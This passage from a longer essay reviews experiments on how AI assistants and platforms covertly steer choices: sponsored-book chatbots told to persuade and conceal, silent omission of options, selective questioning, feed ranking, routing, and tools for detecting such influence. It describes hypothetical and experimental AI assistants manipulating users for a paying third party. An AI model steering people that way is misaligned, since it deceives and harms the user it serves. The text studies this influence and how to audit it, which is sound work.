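The first of two reasons for caution is that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had records of players' picks and rewards, but not of their beliefs. A player might have suspected that both squares gave equal rewards and still preferred the one she could predict. The designers of RaCaS lean towards this kind of explanation because they think regularity itself attracts people. They acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of prediction from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk, and they suggest asking players directly in future.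 The reward counts show that the evidence was lopsided, but we can only infer the belief from them.

The second is that a false estimate needn't involve bad reasoning. It was sensible for a player to judge the squares by what they had paid her. She wrongly assumed that she had seen a fair sample, but people have to assume this most of the time to learn from experience. So the experiments support the view that manipulation produces false beliefs more than the view that it damages a person's thinking. They also don't make the case of the careful Ana, who has no false belief about Oslo, any easier.

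Among the players RaCaS tried to steer, those who divided their picks fairly evenly between the two squares earned 28 rewards on average, and the rest earned 24.6. Players tended to earn less the more they favoured either square. One reason is that the program often had many of the neglected square's rewards left at the end, and players who were still willing to try that square found them. As a group, the players averaged about 25 rewards, which is what they could have expected from tossing a coin. The steering seems to have kept players from earning the extra rewards that a curious player could get, without leaving them worse off than if they had chosen at random.

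The difference was worth about three and a half cents, so players had little reason to try hard. They might have explored more if a month's rent had depended on it. But steering was also harder in the game than it would be for Ana's provider. The program had to place as many rewards on the neglected square as on the target, whereas no rule requires the provider to give Oslo any good days.

### Taking options away

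Both squares stayed on the screen throughout these games, but with the silent omission, Ana never sees the Oslo flights. An assistant could gain a lot by leaving options out if users don't look for them elsewhere.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested this by paying frequent Amazon customers in the United States to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages as they load. The extension hid all of Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, from one group, hid random products from a second, and hid nothing from a third. Participants first shopped for assigned products such as batteries, socks and paper towels, and the researchers then followed their ordinary shopping for eight weeks.

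Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands bought similar products instead. Compared with shoppers who saw everything, they chose products with far fewer reviews, but the prices, delivery terms and star ratings did not differ significantly. They didn't search more, look at more products or visit other shops more often, and they rated the products they received about as highly as the other group did.

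Farronato and colleagues nevertheless estimate that removing the brands would make consumers worse off. In their model of what shoppers value, which they built from the shoppers' choices, the removal lowers *consumer surplus*, the difference between what products are worth to buyers and what buyers pay, by 5.4 percent. About a tenth of the loss comes from other sellers raising their prices, and the rest comes mostly from losing products that some shoppers preferred. The shoppers' own ratings gave little sign of this loss. A provider that asked users whether they were happy with their purchases might miss the effect of its omissions in the same way.

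This supports the worry that people who rely on one source seldom check what it leaves out. But the study doesn't show that Ana would forget about Oslo. A shopper who can't find one brand of battery has no reason to go looking for it if another works equally well, whereas Ana has a job offer in Oslo and asked for flights there by name. The result fits the missing dinner invitation better. Eight weeks is also a short time for people to change where they shop, and the researchers recruited only frequent Amazon users who shopped on a computer.

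Removing options can also help people. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which a fire spreads through a forest on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI system scored every burning tile, and the game faded out low-scoring tiles and prevented the player from choosing them.

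A number, ε, controlled how much choice the player had. The system rescaled its scores so that the best tile got 1 and the worst got 0, then kept every tile whose score was within ε of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. Suppose four tiles have scores of 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. With ε at 1, she can choose any of them. With ε at 0, only the best tile remains, so the system has in effect chosen for her.

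Players did best when ε was about 0.1. They then did about 30 percent better than people who played without help, and about 2 percent better than the AI system playing alone. So even when only good options were left, the players' own judgment still improved the results. Straitouri and colleagues designed the restriction so that people wouldn't need to know when to trust the system. With ordinary advice, players could have ignored the system when it was right.

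The restriction differs from the silent omission because players could see the faded tiles and knew they were burning. Everybody also agreed that the aim was to save trees, whereas Ana's choice between two cities has no agreed score.

Straitouri and colleagues also developed a procedure that tries different values of ε on people to find those with the highest payoff, which in their study was the player's. The procedure would work equally well if a provider replaced that payoff with its own fees. It would then search for the range of options that earned the most fees, and might settle on leaving users two or three, enough for them to still feel they were choosing.

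### Sponsored books

People who read a lot know what sort of book they like, whereas the tasks with squares and burning tiles were unfamiliar. Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books in the United States to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five frontier models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

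The researchers designated a random fifth of the books shown to each reader as sponsored, so a reader who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. In two of the groups, the sponsored books simply came first. In the other three, the researchers also told the chatbot to persuade readers to choose them. In one of these three groups, readers saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In another, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

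After the task, readers said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books they thought it had favoured. A reader's detection score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no promotion. Readers also chose whether to give up their book for a dollar, once before the researchers told them about the sponsorship and once after.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Readers who picked one | Detection score | Change in readers keeping their book, after the explanation |
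|---|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| First in the chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placement alone had little effect. The result for the search page could easily be due to chance. The chat result was clearly above 20 percent, but it did not differ significantly from the search result. Persuasion had a much larger effect, and the label and warning reduced it by an amount that could also be due to chance. On this evidence, what assistants write is a greater concern than the order in which they list things.

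The persuasion figure doesn't show what an assistant could achieve while saying only true things. Salvi and colleagues found few fabrications, but the chatbots often made claims that nobody could check against the catalogue, for example about a book's cultural importance, and they did this much more often for sponsored books. The strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were warnings and reservations about the other books, followed by flat descriptions of those books that gave a reader no reason to be interested. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. But a dull description can be accurate, so an assistant that never said anything false could still have some of this influence.

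The low detection scores also need careful interpretation, because readers in the two placement groups had little to detect. The sponsored books were described no differently from the others, and the order barely affected readers. Only 22 percent of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot openly pushed certain books, which is more worrying. Most of those who noticed could name the favoured books, whereas the few readers in the placement groups who suspected something were not good at naming the right ones. This is a bad sign for Ana, because the arranged month has no suspicious sentence for her to notice.

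Because only 30 to 39 percent of readers in each group had kept their book in the first place, the changes after the explanation are larger than they look. A fall of 5 points from about 35 means that, on balance, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. Most of the others were content with their choice even after learning how they had come to make it. This could mean that the persuasion did them no harm, or that people readily grow attached to whatever they have picked, and the experiment doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how Ana would react if she learned about the fee after signing a lease in Lisbon, when going back would cost far more than a dollar.

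An assistant's power over options lies mostly in choosing which ones a person sees, and the experiment kept that step neutral. When a reader described what she wanted, the system found the five best matches among the catalogue's 5,495 books, and only then did the researchers pick one of the five at random as sponsored. The weak effect of placement is therefore not evidence that logistical control is weak. If a provider filled two of the five places with sponsored books, readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 40 percent of the time. That is 20 points more than with one sponsored book, without influencing anybody's judgment, while putting a sponsored book first added 7 points above chance.

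The difference between 27 percent here and 70 percent in the game with two squares probably has several causes. Readers had their own tastes and could read a description of each book, whereas players knew only what the program let them find out about the squares. Players also made a hundred choices, and the programs responded to each one, while readers chose once from books whose order stayed the same whatever they did.

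Ana's month falls somewhere between the two. She has her own tastes and can read about both cities. But she finds it hard to choose between the offers and is relying on her visits to decide, so the assistant controls much of the evidence that matters to her. With only two visits, it has little chance to try something, see how she reacts and adjust. Over several years of trips, meals and weekends, it would have as many chances as the programs had in the game, but none of these experiments followed anyone for that long. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could make people more trusting or more suspicious. In the game with tripled money, the selfish program profited over just ten rounds by being generous first.

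## Evidence on steering through places and people

The people in those experiments stayed at their screens and met nobody new, so their choices reveal little about steering someone through places and people, the two methods that matter most in Ana's arranged month. Better evidence comes from platforms that already suggest acquaintances, routes and destinations to millions of people.

### Twenty million suggested acquaintances

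LinkedIn's People You May Know feature suggests new contacts to members. In 2015 and again in 2019, the company randomly assigned members to different versions of the feature's algorithm. Some versions suggested more *strong ties*, people who already shared many connections with the member, and others suggested more *weak ties*, people who shared few. The first wave covered over 4 million members and the second more than 16 million. During the second wave, members made about 2 billion new connections and sent more than 70 million job applications, which led to 600,000 new jobs.

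In a 2022 paper in *Science*, Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn, Sinan Aral of MIT and three co-authors used the records to test an old idea in sociology, that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because they hear about different openings. They counted a connection as having led to a job if one member joined a company where the other had worked at least a year earlier, and the two had already been connected for at least a year.

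The suggestions changed whom people connected with, though on average each version added or removed less than one connection per member. Natasha Singer reported in The New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that members who received more suggestions of moderately weak ties were twice as likely to get a job at a new contact's company as those who received more suggestions of strong ties. Still, any single new connection led to a job at most a few times in a thousand. The chance was highest when the two people had about ten connections in common and fell beyond that. In industries that rely less on software, strong ties did more than weak ones to prompt job applications.

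Without the random assignment, the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion. In the raw records, strong ties were correlated with more job moves, probably in part because people who know each other well tend to work in the same field. A provider's records of its users could mislead in the same way. If people who dine with friends in Lisbon often move there, the dinners may have persuaded them, or they may have accepted the invitations because they already liked the city.

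Members could see and ignore every suggestion, but they had little way of knowing that LinkedIn was varying them at random. Under its privacy policy, LinkedIn may use personal data for research on workplace trends. In its policy for outside researchers, it promises that they will not "experiment or perform tests on our members". Singer found that LinkedIn does not explicitly tell members in either policy that it may experiment on them itself. The company told her that it had answered its research questions "without any experimentation on members", although the published paper refers to millions of "experimental subjects".

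Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, said the findings suggest that some users had better access to job opportunities than others. Rajkumar replied that "no one was put at a disadvantage to find a job". That is hard to reconcile with his own result, since members who received the less useful suggestions had a worse chance of getting those particular jobs. He could fairly say that nobody knew beforehand which suggestions would be less useful. Doctors who run drug trials may assign treatments by lot for the same reason, but they ask their patients for consent first.

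Aral defended the research by saying that LinkedIn wanted to learn what worked and then give everyone a better algorithm. By the time of Singer's article, the company had used the findings in several features, including one that notifies members when a contact is hiring, but had not changed People You May Know because of them. Catherine Flick, who studies computing and social responsibility, thought the research was closer to marketing, because it implies that anyone who wants a job should spend more time on LinkedIn.

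LinkedIn also had less control over who its members connected with than Ana's assistant has over who she meets. A LinkedIn member had to notice a suggestion, send a request and wait for a stranger to accept, whereas Ana only has to turn up when the assistant invites her friends to Lisbon.

### Whom people follow after the ranking stops

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the LinkedIn experiments to showing whether a platform's influence on someone's contacts outlasts the algorithm that produced it. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid users of the social network X in the United States to keep to one of two feed settings for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The ranked feed adds posts from accounts she doesn't follow,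 hides some posts from accounts she does, and reorders the rest.

The researchers assigned the settings at random, regardless of which one a person had used before. Some people therefore switched from chronological to ranked, some switched the other way, and the rest kept the setting they had.

| After seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
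|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Consider the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching to the ranked feed changed people, but switching away did not reverse the effect. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people new to it began following conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would then keep appearing under either setting.

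To check this, the researchers used a browser extension that recorded what each person's feed would contain under both settings. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked setting contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A chronological feed draws only on accounts the user follows, so the ranking had changed whose posts people would see even with the ranking turned off.

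This is the best evidence so far that steering through people can outlast the system that did it, but it has gaps. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and nobody checked months later whether the newcomers still followed the same accounts. The people who switched away from the ranked feed had mostly been using it by default, while those on the chronological feed had chosen it, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers measured both follows and opinions, but they inferred that the follows helped change the opinions. Party loyalty didn't change, and the shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents.

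X gained from the ranked feed because people who switched to it used the platform more. The activists gained followers. Participants knew which setting they were on because the researchers paid them to keep it, but nobody had told them what that setting promoted.

The result also helps explain an earlier one. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on their political attitudes. This may be less reassuring than many people thought, because if ranking works partly by changing whom people follow, removing it will not show the effects it has already had. If Ana's assistant spent a year introducing her to people in Lisbon and then stopped, she would still know them and they would still invite her to things.

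Asking people openly to follow someone new seems to achieve very little. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, bought advertisements on X aimed at followers of five prominent spreaders of health misinformation. The ads asked them to follow either the main US public health agency or a team of scientists who explain health research. The ads appeared 28,582 times over three days in February 2025, and about 1 percent of appearances led to a click. The scientists shared their follower list, which showed three new follows from 14,471 ad appearances. The agency declined to share its list, so the number of followers it gained is unknown.

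Kurek and colleagues showed each group of users one of four short advertisements, all for sources that this audience was likely to distrust, whereas for seven weeks X's ranking showed people posts chosen to engage them. Because of these differences, the results don't establish that hidden influence works and open influence doesn't. But they suggest why steering someone through the people she meets might be effective. A user who would scroll past a request to meet somebody may still come to like a person she keeps running into.

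### Maps that move drivers

Ride-hailing companies need drivers in particular places but usually leave them to decide where to wait. Uber therefore shows drivers a heatmap of the busiest areas, where *surge pricing* raises fares when riders outnumber cars. In Susser's example, Uber removed the figures from this kind of map in 2015.

Uber's surge-pricing map failed for some drivers in ten cities while others could still see it. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, the company's own research, used this accident to measure the map's effect by comparing how the two groups' behaviour changed. Seeing the map explained between 10 and 60 percent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. The range is wide, but even its lower end is a substantial effect for a coloured map. Seeing the map also affected drivers' revenue.

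Few people would call the map manipulative, because drivers understood what it was for and the higher fares gave them a good reason to move. Surge pricing continued for the drivers whose maps failed in the outage, so the effect of seeing the fares could be separated from the effect of the fares themselves. Fewer of those drivers went where surge pricing applied. A company that controls what people see of a city can therefore influence where they go without changing the city itself.

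The influence is weaker when acting on it takes effort. In *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2022) gave 576 US drivers hypothetical choices about where to go. Drivers were more willing to go to an area the platform recommended if it offered surge pay, and less willing if it was far away. The study used a questionnaire and didn't observe real trips, though its results fit common sense. Ana's assistant removes most of that effort by booking the trip for her.

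### Routes nobody asked about

Someone following a navigation app usually knows less than an Uber driver does about why it sends her one way rather than another. Google made use of this in a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google's researchers picked about 100 often-congested stretches of road in each city and altered Google Maps to prefer other routes with similar travel times. They switched the altered version on and off for whole cities on alternating days. Assigning individual drivers at random wouldn't have worked as well, because each car that leaves a crowded road speeds up the cars that stay on it.

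Fewer than 2 percent of trips received a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35 percent across all the roads affected. This was steering through place in a modest sense, since it changed which streets people drove down. All road users gained a little, including people who didn't use the app. The changes in traffic imply that enough drivers took the new routes to affect speeds, but the researchers didn't report asking any drivers whether they would have agreed to this.

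It isn't clear whether anyone told the drivers. Google declined to comment when the news site SFGate asked whether it had informed them or the city authorities, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, said the team had deliberately worked "at the margin" because if the roads improved too noticeably, more people would drive and the gains would disappear.

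Most drivers would probably accept a slightly different route if it meant emptier roads. Ana would have little to complain about if the provider's only rule for her had been to spread travellers over more trains. Someone who objects to domination would still mind that one company could redirect part of a city's traffic without asking anybody.

Navigation apps can also redirect people without anyone intending it. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes how, in 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The drivers wanted a faster trip, but they jammed the streets for residents. The paper's own evidence about how routing concentrates traffic comes from simulations, not from records of what drivers chose.

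### Paying for visits

The mobile game Pokémon Go, released in 2016, sent people to particular businesses for a fee, which nobody paid for in the previous cases. Players walk around real streets to find imaginary creatures, and certain real places give them supplies or let them hold contests. Niantic, which made the game, let businesses become such places and charged them by how many players came. McDonald's signed up nearly 3,000 of its restaurants in Japan.

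The arrangement is much like the relocation firm's fee for each newcomer to Lisbon. Sponsored places carried the sponsor's name, so players could tell McDonald's was involved, though they may not have known it was paying for each visit. Niantic counted the visits, but we can't tell from the count how many of those players would have walked into a McDonald's anyway. We therefore have to infer the effect of sponsorship on where people went from what businesses were willing to pay.

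Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, expects something more personal. *Augmented reality* places computer-generated objects in a person's view of her real surroundings, usually through glasses or a headset. Rosenberg imagines a sports fan who sees a passer-by wearing his team's jersey, with an advertisement for a bar a few blocks ahead. The passer-by doesn't exist, and other people on the street see someone else or nobody. Rosenberg is warning about what companies could build, and offers no experiment showing that the scene would change where people go. The imaginary passer-by would also give the fan a false belief about who is on the street, so this is a weaker example of steering without deception than Ana's calendar, in which the flights and the friends are real.

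### How much a place can matter

Getting someone to take another street or visit a restaurant may have no lasting consequences, but where a person lives can have large ones, as a US government experiment called Moving to Opportunity showed. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled about 4,600 families living in public housing in poor parts of five cities. A lottery gave some families help finding a home and a rent voucher they could use only in a neighbourhood with little poverty. Others received an ordinary voucher, and a third group received no new voucher.

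Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz followed up on the children in 2016. Those who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery, and whose families moved with the restricted voucher, earned about $3,500 a year (31 percent) more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the group without vouchers. Children who were teenagers when their families entered gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because moving disrupted their lives and left them less time to benefit. The parents earned no more than before.

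The families knew exactly what the voucher required, so nobody steered them covertly, and they were the ones who gained. The earnings figures measure the effect of living somewhere for years, which an assistant couldn't produce by scheduling a weekend. They are evidence of what is at stake in Ana's choice of city, but the take-up of the vouchers is more relevant to how easily someone could sway it. Only about half the families offered the restricted voucher used it, even though it was worth a great deal and came with a counsellor's help, so making a move easier is often not enough to get people to move.

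### An experiment with two visits

No one seems to have published an experiment in which an AI assistant arranged people's meetings or visits and researchers measured those people's later choices. Existing studies cover only parts of Ana's month, with LinkedIn varying the people and Google varying the roads. Salvi and colleagues studied assistants that recommend things, but the participants were choosing books. Researchers could test this directly if the choice were less serious than a career.

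Suppose researchers offered remote workers a free two-month stay in either of two cities and recruited those who couldn't decide. Each participant would get an assistant that planned one short visit to each city within a month. A coin toss would determine which city each participant's assistant favoured. Even if one city were nicer, people would choose the city their assistant favoured about half the time if the steering had no effect.

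For one group, the assistant would vary only the timing, scheduling the favoured city for a free weekend and the other for a dawn arrival in a busy week. For a second group, it would schedule both visits at equally good times but invite friends or friendly locals only in the favoured city. A third group would get both treatments, and a fourth would get neither. In every group, both trips would be on the calendar, everything the assistant wrote would be true, and participants could move any entry with one message. The researchers could then see whether the effects of timing and company add up, and how many people moved an entry.

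Before the participants chose, the researchers would ask what they believed about each city, how sure they were, and whether they thought they had seen it at its best. Their answers would distinguish someone who blames the city for her tiredness from someone who allows for her tiredness and still prefers the place she knows better. Philosophers disagree about whether the second person has been manipulated, and nobody knows how common her response is.

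The researchers would explain the coin toss before any booking became final and let people change their minds. This would protect participants and show how many still wanted the city they had picked. The LinkedIn debate is a reason to ask for consent at the start as well, while admitting that the researchers are holding something back. This could make participants more watchful than ordinary users and so understate the effect. Six months after the stay, the researchers could ask participants whom they were still in touch with, to see whether new friendships last as the follows on X seem to.

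The main obstacle is cost. If the arrangement moved choices by five percentage points, from 50 to 55 percent, each steered group would need about 800 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. At 1.4 points, the effect in the nudge units' trials, each group would need about 10,000 people and 20,000 trips. Few universities could pay for that. A provider with a million users could run the larger version without paying for travel, since its users pay for their own.

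## Whether the influence can be detected

Researchers who ran the experiment with two visits would know which city each assistant favoured, because they assigned it by coin toss, but Ana has no such record. If her assistant had told her that the cheapest flight to Oslo cost €900, she could look up the fare and catch the lie. The silent omission gives her nothing to look up, because everything on her list is true and the evidence is the flights and the dinner left off it. Even placement that hides nothing is hard to notice, since the readers whom Salvi and colleagues studied could seldom say which books had simply been placed first.

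Sometimes someone else is better placed to notice the influence. In 2021 American Airlines complained that a new fare display from the technology firm Sabre favoured Delta and in places left out, hid or misrepresented American's products, as the travel news site Skift (2021) reported. American could tell because it knew what it sold. Ana's friend in Oslo also knows that Ana's reply is missing, but will probably assume that Ana is busy.

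### Compared with what?

To say that the assistant steered Ana, we need to compare what it showed her with a *baseline*, meaning what it would have shown her without steering. There are several reasonable baselines. Suppose airlines are selling 40 suitable flights to Lisbon and 10 to Oslo, and the assistant lists five, all to Lisbon. Suppose also that its digests that week mention 12 of her 60 messages, but not the dinner.

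| Baseline | No flights to Oslo | No dinner invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Happens 31% of the time | Happens 80% of the time |
| Ana's own search | She would have found some | She would probably have seen it |
| Her stated instructions | Contradicts them, since she asked to visit both cities | She gave none about dinners |
| A loyal assistant | It would have listed some | It would have told her |

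Neither omission is remarkable when compared with what random selection would produce. The flights would look more suspicious if Ana asked again and Oslo kept being left out, because three independent random lists would all omit it only 3 percent of the time. This comparison is easy to calculate, but Ana didn't want randomly chosen flights. She would be grateful for an assistant that always picked cheap direct ones, even though its choices would also depart from chance.

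Ana's own search is closer to what Cen, Mądry and Shah propose for social media in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023). They would let a platform filter what a user sees as long as the result stays close to her *baseline feed*, meaning what she would see without filtering, such as a chronological feed. Two feeds are close if they would have similar effects on her decisions. An auditor can test this by trying inputs and looking at outputs, without seeing the algorithm or anyone's private data. Ana's inbox could serve as the baseline feed for her digest. Her month has no baseline because it had no plan until the assistant made one.

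Instructions are the easiest baseline to check, but they cover only what the user thought to say. Checking against them also can't distinguish steering from poor work. Lo (2026) found this in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, which tested language models that recommended flats. Lo invented 150 renters in New York and gave the models a pool of 120 real listings for each. A recommendation was *strictly dominated* if the same pool held a flat that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. This test doesn't require guessing how much a renter would pay for a shorter commute.

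The models broke a renter's stated requirements in 1.8 percent of recommendations, but 39 percent of the flats they recommended were strictly dominated by another available flat, compared with 55 percent of random picks. Rent on the recommended flats exceeded the best available by an average of $498 a month, compared with $261 for random picks. No one was paying for flats to be hidden. The models seem to handle long lists poorly, since the cheapest suitable flat appeared in 94 percent of answers when there were ten flats to choose from and 54 percent when there were eighty. An assistant's failure to mention a cheaper flat is therefore weak evidence that it is steering the renter for a hidden fee.

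Whether a real feed looks divisive can also depend on the baseline. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one and with one built from the tweets readers said they wanted. The ranked timeline seemed to polarise readers more than the chronological one, but its effect on how they saw their own political group and the other side did not differ significantly from that of the timeline based on their stated preferences.

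Comparison with a loyal assistant fits Ana's complaint best. It is also the only one of the four comparisons that clearly counts against the arranged month, since she gave no instruction about weeks and a random schedule would put Oslo in the worst of four weeks a quarter of the time. It is fairer to imagine a loyal assistant of the same ability with no fee to earn, because Lo's models would count as disloyal next to one that never overlooks anything. That assistant would make mistakes too, but they would not keep favouring Lisbon. However, nobody outside the provider can see what it would have done.

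### The same answer from two different people

An assistant can also steer by choosing what to ask. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Jiapeng Li tested this on simulated shoppers. Each shopper faced two products with known scores for three qualities, and had hidden weights for how much she valued each quality. A language model asked her one question, which she answered honestly. A separate recommender then chose a product using the catalogue, the question and her answer, without knowing which product was sponsored.

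After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40 percent). Li then told the questioner that the platform gained from one product, but also told it to remain helpful, and the figure stayed at 40 percent. It rose to 70 percent when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main strength but not its rival's. Compared with neutral questions, these questions left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

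One of Li's examples concerns two pairs of headphones. Call the first quality sound.

| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Pair B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

The first shopper gives sound 68 percent of the weight, comfort 22 percent and battery life 10 percent. The second swaps the weights for sound and comfort. A product's value to a shopper is the weighted average of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a small penalty if it costs more than the other. For the first shopper, pair A is worth

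*0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760*

and pair B is worth 0.525. For the second shopper, A is worth 0.530 and B is worth 0.801. So they should buy different headphones.

The assistant asks which matters more, comfort or battery life. Both shoppers truthfully say comfort, and it recommends pair B to both. Pair B suits only the second shopper, but the two transcripts are identical, so nobody could tell from them which shopper was badly served. A question about sound and comfort would have revealed the difference between the shoppers. Ana's assistant could steer her in the same way by asking whether she would rather live near old friends or near an airport. She would say friends, and the work, which may be better in Oslo, would never come up.

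A language model judged 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that left her noticeably worse off. But it also found that the question in all 20 failed to cover the real trade-off between the products. An auditor can therefore check transcripts for lopsided questions, even without knowing which shoppers were harmed.

Li invented the shoppers, their weights and the payoffs, and built every product category on the same template, so the rise to 70 percent doesn't show how often real people would buy the wrong product. The rise also required an explicit order to leave out the rival's strength. In the flight experiments, a mild suggestion from the company was enough, but the model making the recommendation had information about which airlines paid.

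### Tools that read the conversation

Some researchers have built tools that watch a chat and warn the user. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, put an animated dog beside the conversation. It barks when a separate language model finds one of five tactics, including flattery and *brand bias*, in the latest exchange. They tested it on 150 people, using a chatbot scripted to slant some of its suggestions. People without the dog followed the slanted suggestions 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for people who got warnings they could dismiss. Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80 percent never flagged a slanted one.

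A detector that looks for brand bias in unequal wording, such as several warm sentences for one hotel and one flat sentence for another, would not flag Ana's travel plan. Her list describes each Lisbon flight in the same plain way and includes no Oslo flights to compare. A tool with a category for half-answered requests might catch the missing Oslo flights, because Ana named two cities and the reply covers one. It would still miss the dinner, which neither she nor the assistant has mentioned.

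Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a larger effect. The 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim on a 100-point scale without help, and 3.3 points, or 78 percent less, with an interface that labelled the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives.

The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, which the researchers had it write before each reply. They had also tried having a language model label the text alone, but its agreement with two human coders was only 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, so even people found it difficult to name the tactic. The 78 percent figure therefore shows what accurate warnings can do, but it is little evidence of whether an outsider could produce them.

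*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) describes an earlier attempt at detection that raised almost no false alarms but missed 73 percent of the assistants instructed to manipulate simulated users. Scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 instead of asking for a yes or no cut the misses to 20 percent. Those assistants relied on flattery, anxiety and reassurance, all of which appear in the wording, unlike a silent omission.

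### Asking a second assistant

Ana could give her digest to another assistant and ask whether anything is missing, but this is a poor way to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check AI-written medical notes against the consultation. They gave each model pairs of notes that differed by one error and recorded how often it scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would achieve this half the time. Across eight designs, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found that language models are bad at noticing deleted text, and worse when less of it is deleted.

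Fox and colleagues think the models struggle because an omission leaves no text to examine. Performance improved when a model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught 37 percent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6 percent of sound ones. That detection rate is still low, but Ana's case is easier. Her messages are already separate items, so the second assistant could check whether each one appears in the digest. The dinner would turn up on a list of 48 left-out messages, most of them dull. To get that list, she would have to let another company read her mail.

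She could instead ask the second assistant to plan the month from scratch. If it finds ten flights to Oslo, she knows that the first one left them out, though not why. If both leave them out, she still can't be sure that there are none, because both may have searched the same travel site, and that site may promote some options over others. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping and booking agents in simulated marketplaces that use ranking, pricing and page design to push randomly chosen products, regardless of what the user asked for. Two agents steered by the same site would recommend the same products, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal its influence.

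### Repeating the request

Assistants also disagree for reasons unrelated to steering. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, on average only 18 percent of the products it named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated different names for the same phone as different phones. But ChatGPT's answers still differed from one another about as much as they differed from Google's, so a product's absence from one answer is very weak evidence of steering.

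They also sent each question through the API, the connection that software developers use, because many audits rely on it. For the same question sent moments apart, ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12 percent of their source websites. An auditor who tests the API may therefore be studying something that consumers never see. The API data also showed that a ChatGPT search returned 37 web pages on average, and the answer cited about three.

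A café owner whose business is never recommended by AI assistants can't conclude that a rival paid, because being left out is normal even over thousands of answers. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars on Google's maps in two areas of Bali, then collected 2,208 answers from four assistants. The assistants never recommended 85.6 percent of the places. Having a website and many reviews made a place more likely to appear, while a higher star rating did not. The company that ran and funded the study discloses a commercial interest in the subject, but the full list of venues makes its main figure easy to check.

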